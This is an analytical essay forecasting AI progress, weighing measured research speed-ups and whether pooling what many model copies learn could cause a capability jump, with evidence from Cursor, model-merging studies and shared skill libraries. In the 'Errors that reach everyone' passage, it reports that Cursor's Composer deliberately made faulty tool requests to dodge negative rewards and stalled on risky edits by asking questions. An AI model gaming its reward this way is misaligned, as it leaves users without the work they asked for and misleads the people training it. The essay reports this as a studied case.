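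According to the amended filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024 (Business Standard, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). These figures are poor measures of research speed. If progress doubles while code output rises 45-fold, either most of the extra code is less valuable than the old code or something other than code limits the work.

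Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude helps to build the next and that this strengthens the company's leading position. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this feedback loop as the core of the company's business plan. Anthropic therefore has a reason to overstate the effect. It also has reasons to understate it, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk and declaring the threshold met would draw attention to the company's safety promises. This makes the filing better evidence than a remark in an interview, though METR's assessment is more useful for judging the size of the effect.

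### Putting the measured speed-up into the forecast

If AI is already speeding up research, the earlier calculation shouldn't wait until mid-2028 to include it. At the start of October 2026, 5.25 years of ordinary research remained before the start of 2032. Dividing that by METR's figures gives these dates:

| Speed-up from October 2026 | Date of human-level learning |
|---|---|
| 1.3, METR's low figure | Autumn 2030 |
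| 1.4, models from all developers | Mid-2030 |
| 2, METR's main estimate | May 2029 |
| 3, METR's high figure | Mid-2028 |

For Kokotajlo's forecast of the end of 2028 to hold, the average speed-up from October 2026 would need to be about 2.3, which is within METR's range. On this calculation, his forecast no longer depends on a sevenfold jump after the automated coder arrives.

The dates are probably too early, though. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at one company, while Patel's editor has to learn from a few vague corrections. Patel may also have allowed for some help from AI when he chose 2032, in which case the table counts that help twice. The calculation also leaves out any months of real experience that research can't speed up.

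The speed-up may also change. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles over the next 12 months but was not confident about this. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, which would make Patel's date too late. But according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI systems still can't produce their successors unaided, though they might be able to soon. If he is right, people still do work that AI can't, and that work will increasingly limit the speed of progress.

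Companies and governments can also slow research deliberately. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, reports that the company postponed training its next base model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Delays of that length would hardly change the results in the table. Amodei also wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, which could matter more because three of Anthropic's recent internal models finished training between July and October. At that rate, researchers would usually have to work with a model one or two versions old.

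## Would pooling what many copies learn cause a sudden jump in capability?

An AI company could pool what many copies of a model learn in separate jobs by combining it into one model. New copies would then not have to start almost from the beginning, as a skilled employee's successor does. Patel argued in June 2025 that pooling could turn a model that learned like an ordinary person into something close to a superintelligence. By December he expected a more gradual change.

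### Patel's argument and his revision

His original argument, in a Dwarkesh Podcast essay, has four steps:

1. Companies put copies of one model to work in jobs throughout the economy.
2. Each copy learns its job from experience, as a person would.
3. The copies combine what they have learned, so that "one AI is basically learning how to do every single job in the world".
4. The combined model may soon function as a superintelligence, without any further advance in algorithms.

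Patel called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". The AI systems would improve by working rather than by writing code for smarter successors, and no single copy would need to be smarter than a good employee.

The argument depends heavily on the second step, and Patel expected companies to reach it in stages. The June essay predicts a "huge discontinuity" in the value of AI models once continual learning is solved, but also that a broken early version will come first, because companies have an incentive to release any innovation quickly. If customers get a series of steadily better versions, a discontinuity seems unlikely.

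*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives up the idea of a sudden jump. Patel accepted that a company that suddenly and completely solved continual learning would win the race. He expected instead that one company would make some initial progress, and that rivals would work out the method by using the product, then soon copy and slightly improve it. He noted that earlier advantages that were supposed to compound, such as having more chat users, had done little to reduce competition.

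He also expected diminishing returns. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal, and the next 1,000 would learn less. He doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed, and suspected that the gains would follow a power law in the number of copies. If each tenfold increase in copies cut the model's mistakes by 21%, for example, going from 1,000 copies to a million would only halve them.

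If rivals copy a method quickly, no company will dominate the market, but AI as a whole could still jump in capability, with several companies making the jump within months of one another. Only diminishing returns and the gradual improvement of the method itself are reasons to expect a smaller jump.

Patel still expected that, within a decade or two, there would be billions of human-like intelligences that can copy and merge what they learn. He credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with suggesting that specialised agents might learn on the job and send what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which would train on it in batches.

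The 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay keeps the idea that a model will improve from its work with all its users. Patel complains that running models for customers takes 30 to 50% of an AI company's computing power and does almost nothing to improve those models. But he also says that knowledge of one particular workplace, such as how an organisation fits together and what tends to go wrong there, can't go into a shared training run. This is a large concession, because a merged model without such knowledge might be well trained in every occupation and still have to learn each actual job.

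### How much experience would the copies gain?

Suppose 100,000 copies of a model each work 40 hours a week. Counting 2,000 hours as a working year, their combined experience is:

100,000 × 40 ÷ 2,000 = 2,000 working years per week

Most of the copies' experience would repeat what the model already knew or apply to only one office. If 1% is new and useful elsewhere, that is still 20 years of experience a week, or about half a human career.

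The 20 years cover every job the copies do. Spread evenly over 500 occupations, they come to 80 hours each, so the model would gain two weeks of useful experience in each occupation for every week that passed. That is fast, but not a sudden jump, and it is impressive mainly because it would happen in 500 occupations at once.

The calculation also assumes that a model learns as much from an hour of work as a person does. A reader who replied to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggested that AI might need, for example, 1,000 times as much data. The table shows how much 100,000 copies would learn at different levels of sample efficiency, still assuming that 1% of their experience is useful.

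| Experience the model needs, compared with a person | Useful learning per week, all copies together |
|---|---|
| The same | 20 person-years |
| 10 times as much | 2 person-years |
| 100 times as much | 10 person-weeks |
| 1,000 times as much | 1 person-week |

In the bottom row, 100,000 AI workers together learn about as much in a week as one person would if everything that week were new and useful. Pooling then only makes up for the model's poor sample efficiency.

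The reader who suggested the figure of 1,000 was more hopeful, because he imagined the copies collecting data on purpose. If 50,000 copies all worked on one skill the company had chosen, they would learn it 50 times as fast as a person even with that handicap. He made an exception for skills such as winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 wars. Patel's video editor has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the channel has only one owner and extra copies can't make him give more corrections.

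Pooling should help most with rare events. If a fault turns up once in 100,000 working weeks, one engineer would see it about once every 2,000 years, while 100,000 copies would see it about once a week. In jobs where rare faults cause most of the damage, the millionth copy may well encounter something important, so Patel's example of consultants probably understates the value of having many copies. But the model would still have to learn the right lesson from one or two cases, which current training methods do badly.

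### Could a jump happen without pooling?

Greenblatt compares a training run of 10²⁷ operations with a human lifetime of about 3 × 10²³, which suggests that the jump could come before any pooling. If learning took no more computation than it does in a brain, a developer could give a model thousands of lifetimes of study and practice before any customer used it. Pooling would then add knowledge of particular workplaces to a model whose capability had already jumped.

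Greenblatt cautioned, though, that a superintelligence might not follow so quickly if efficient learning needed a lot of computation. If 40 working years count as one lifetime, the 2,000 years that 100,000 copies work each week are equal to 50 lifetimes. Learning from all of them at the brain's cost would take:

50 × 3 × 10²³ = 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations

That is 1.5% of the compute for the large training run, and a leading developer could use that much every week. If learning took 1,000 times as much compute as it does in a brain, learning from each week's experience would take as much as 15 such runs. The developer would have to ignore most of its copies' experience, and the model would improve only as fast as the developer could build data centres.

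Such a learner could still be worth its cost to a single employer with few corrections to process. Learning on the job could therefore become common well before any company could afford to learn from everything that all the copies of its AI do.

### Training one model on everyone's sessions

The most direct way to pool experience is to collect records of the copies' work and train one model on them. The code editor Cursor has published some of the best evidence on how well this works. (SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).)

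Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trained it on those choices. In a simplified version of the method, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

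0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward by making only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The real reward also depends on the size of the edit.

The training rule needs examples from the current version of the model, because data from an earlier version don't show what the current one would do. Cursor therefore had to release each update to its users and gather their reactions before it could calculate the next. In September 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours, or at least 25 million requests at Cursor's rate of more than 400 million a day.

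The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 79 suggestions and they would accept 38% of them, or about 30 again. Rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. On these figures, the model learned to make fewer unwanted suggestions but gave programmers hardly any more edits that they wanted. This is a real improvement for people who dislike interruptions, but it is modest given how much data was used.

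By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method on Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the new version before releasing it. When Cursor compared versions on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The researchers say that the signal is noisy and that progress requires large batches of data.

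Live use does not seem to have become the main source of Composer's progress, even though Cursor has unusually good access to its users' reactions. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits the next major improvement to more training, 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and a form of self-distillation that inserts a hint at the point where the model made a mistake.

#### Conflicting lessons

All of Tab's users teach it the same skill, but training across many jobs would often give a model conflicting lessons. If 60% of firms want long comments in their code and 40% want none, a model that can't tell the firms apart does best by always writing long comments, which is the wrong choice for the other 40%.

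Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would reduce such conflicts but also divide the data. If Cursor split Tab's requests evenly among 10,000 organisations, each would provide 40,000 a day. One organisation would need 625 days to supply the 25 million requests that Tab used in one of its shorter rounds. Adapting an already good model should take much less data, but probably still far more than a small firm produces.

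#### Errors that reach everyone

Pooling also spreads bad lessons. Cursor originally threw away examples in which Composer made a faulty tool request, so Composer learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail a task and thereby avoid a negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. If this had not been corrected, Composer would have made far fewer edits.

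Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users complain when the work isn't done. This is fair for code, where a missing edit is obvious within minutes. It applies less well to work whose faults stay hidden, such as drafting contracts, where 100,000 copies could all keep repeating the same bad clause.

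Employers may also refuse to share their records. The sessions most worth learning from often show how a successful firm does its work, and the firm has good reason to keep those from a model its competitors also use.

### Combining changes to the weights

A developer could leave the records where they are, let each copy train its own weights and combine only the changes. Federated learning works this way, with each participant keeping its data and sending updates to a central server. The simplest way to combine updates is to average them. If a copy at a law firm raises one weight by 0.6 and nine copies in other jobs leave it unchanged, averaging raises it by only 0.06, which may be too little to preserve what the law firm's copy learned.

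Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how much each additional specialist contributes. They trained specialists in nine subjects, including algebra, biology and code, from base models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. They then tested 10,866 merged models on unseen text. The average error followed a simple formula:

error = floor + A ÷ (k + b)

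Here k is the number of specialists merged, and A and b are constants fitted to the data. The floor is the error that would remain however many specialists the researchers merged, and it was lower for larger models. If b is zero, merging five specialists removes 80% of the gap between a single specialist and the floor, and merging nine removes 89%. If the formula held for 100,000 specialists, adding the other 99,991 would remove only the remaining 11%.

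Patel guessed that the curve would flatten like this. It flattens because averaging cancels out the differences between the specialists and keeps what their changes have in common. That works well when the differences are mostly noise. But specialists also differ in what they know about how their own firms work, and a plain average would tend to remove this local knowledge, which is what makes an experienced worker valuable.

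The study's results on interference between subjects are less discouraging. Merged models performed nearly as well as a model trained on all the subjects together, and merging took negligible computing time. Larger models were also easier to merge. But the nine subjects were all in maths, science and programming, so they have more in common than nursing, tax law and comedy editing do. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, which may differ from how well they would do a job. They also note that methods that weight some specialists more than others could follow a different curve.

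### Sharing notes and skills

Copies can pool written lessons without any change to their weights. This could therefore start before researchers solve continual learning in the model itself, and in a small way it already has. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, describe a system from Alibaba that builds a shared library of skill files from many users' sessions. During the day it records what each agent tried, what went wrong and how the user responded. At night it does the following:

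1. It groups the sessions by the skill that the agents used.
2. Another agent compares the successes with the failures and decides whether to revise the skill, write a new one or leave things alone.
3. The system runs the old and new versions on tasks from that day, using the same tools.
4. If the new version does better, every agent receives it the next morning.

Repeated experience is useful when many copies pool what they learn, although it mostly wastes computation in ordinary training. If ten users try the same skill in different settings and it fails for three of them, comparing the results can show what the skill gets wrong. Ma and colleagues observe that a single user rarely produces enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a fix that suits only one case.

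They simulated eight users for six days, with the model Qwen3-Max doing the work, and report significant improvements on a set of realistic agent tasks. Their claim that the shared library can't get worse over time, because the system accepts only improvements, is too strong. The model itself judges which version did better, using a sample of recent tasks, so a change could pass the test and still cause harm on tasks outside the sample. The nightly tests also use extra computation, because each candidate has to be run on real tasks from start to finish.

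Other projects add more safeguards. *SkillsVote* (2026) splits each session into smaller tasks, works out whether a skill was responsible for each result, and adds only successful discoveries that other agents can reuse. This should keep out many false lessons, but useful warnings from failed attempts may not reach the other copies. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) concludes that shared libraries depend on the quality of updates and control over how they spread.

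*FederatedSkill* (2026) keeps raw records private by having each agent review its own sessions and upload only a proposed change to the library, such as a new skill or a correction. A server merges the proposals much as programmers merge their edits to shared code. A carelessly written skill could still reveal a client's prices or methods.

The same paper argues that a single library of skills rarely suits everyone, so its system adapts the shared skills to each user. An AI video editor might learn from thousands of other channels that viewers often leave during long introductions. It would still have to find out from its own channel's owner whether he wants to shorten his introductions to keep those viewers. This kind of pooling could make the AI a much better editor on its first day without helping it learn faster after that.

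### Conditions for a jump and for a steady rise

A jump is most likely if one new method brings sample efficiency close to the human level in a single step and needs little enough compute to run on everything the copies do. The copies would also have to be at work already, or the developer would need enough spare chips to deploy them quickly. Lessons from thousands of jobs would have to combine without erasing one another, and employers would have to allow their use.

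Stored records could make the jump larger. A company that had kept a year of sessions from 100,000 copies would have about 100,000 working years of experience ready for the new method. If 1% of that were useful, the first update would add 1,000 years of new lessons. But many customers forbid this use of their data, and records of an old model's actions may not be enough for a better model to learn how its own choices would turn out.

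These conditions would be easiest to meet inside an AI company, where research agents do similar work, the company owns the records, and experiments reveal many of the agents' mistakes. Pooling could then add to the research speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic, even if no outside employer shared anything. Such a jump would start in AI research and reach other jobs later.

If learning methods improve a little with each release, capability is more likely to rise steadily. The rise would be steadier still if computation limits how much experience a developer can use, if confidential knowledge stays with each employer, and if new copies mostly repeat what others have already seen. Cursor's small gains and the flattening curve for merged models both fit this pattern. But both come from methods that need a lot of data, so they are weak evidence about what would happen with a much more data-efficient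 learner.

The two cases differ mainly in timing. Suppose today's models need 1,000 times as much experience as a person, and that the figure falls tenfold every two years. The same 100,000 copies would take six years to go from one person-week of useful learning a week to 20 person-years a week, and employers would see the intermediate stages. If a single release closed the whole gap, the copies would start learning 1,000 times as fast on the day the developer switched it on.
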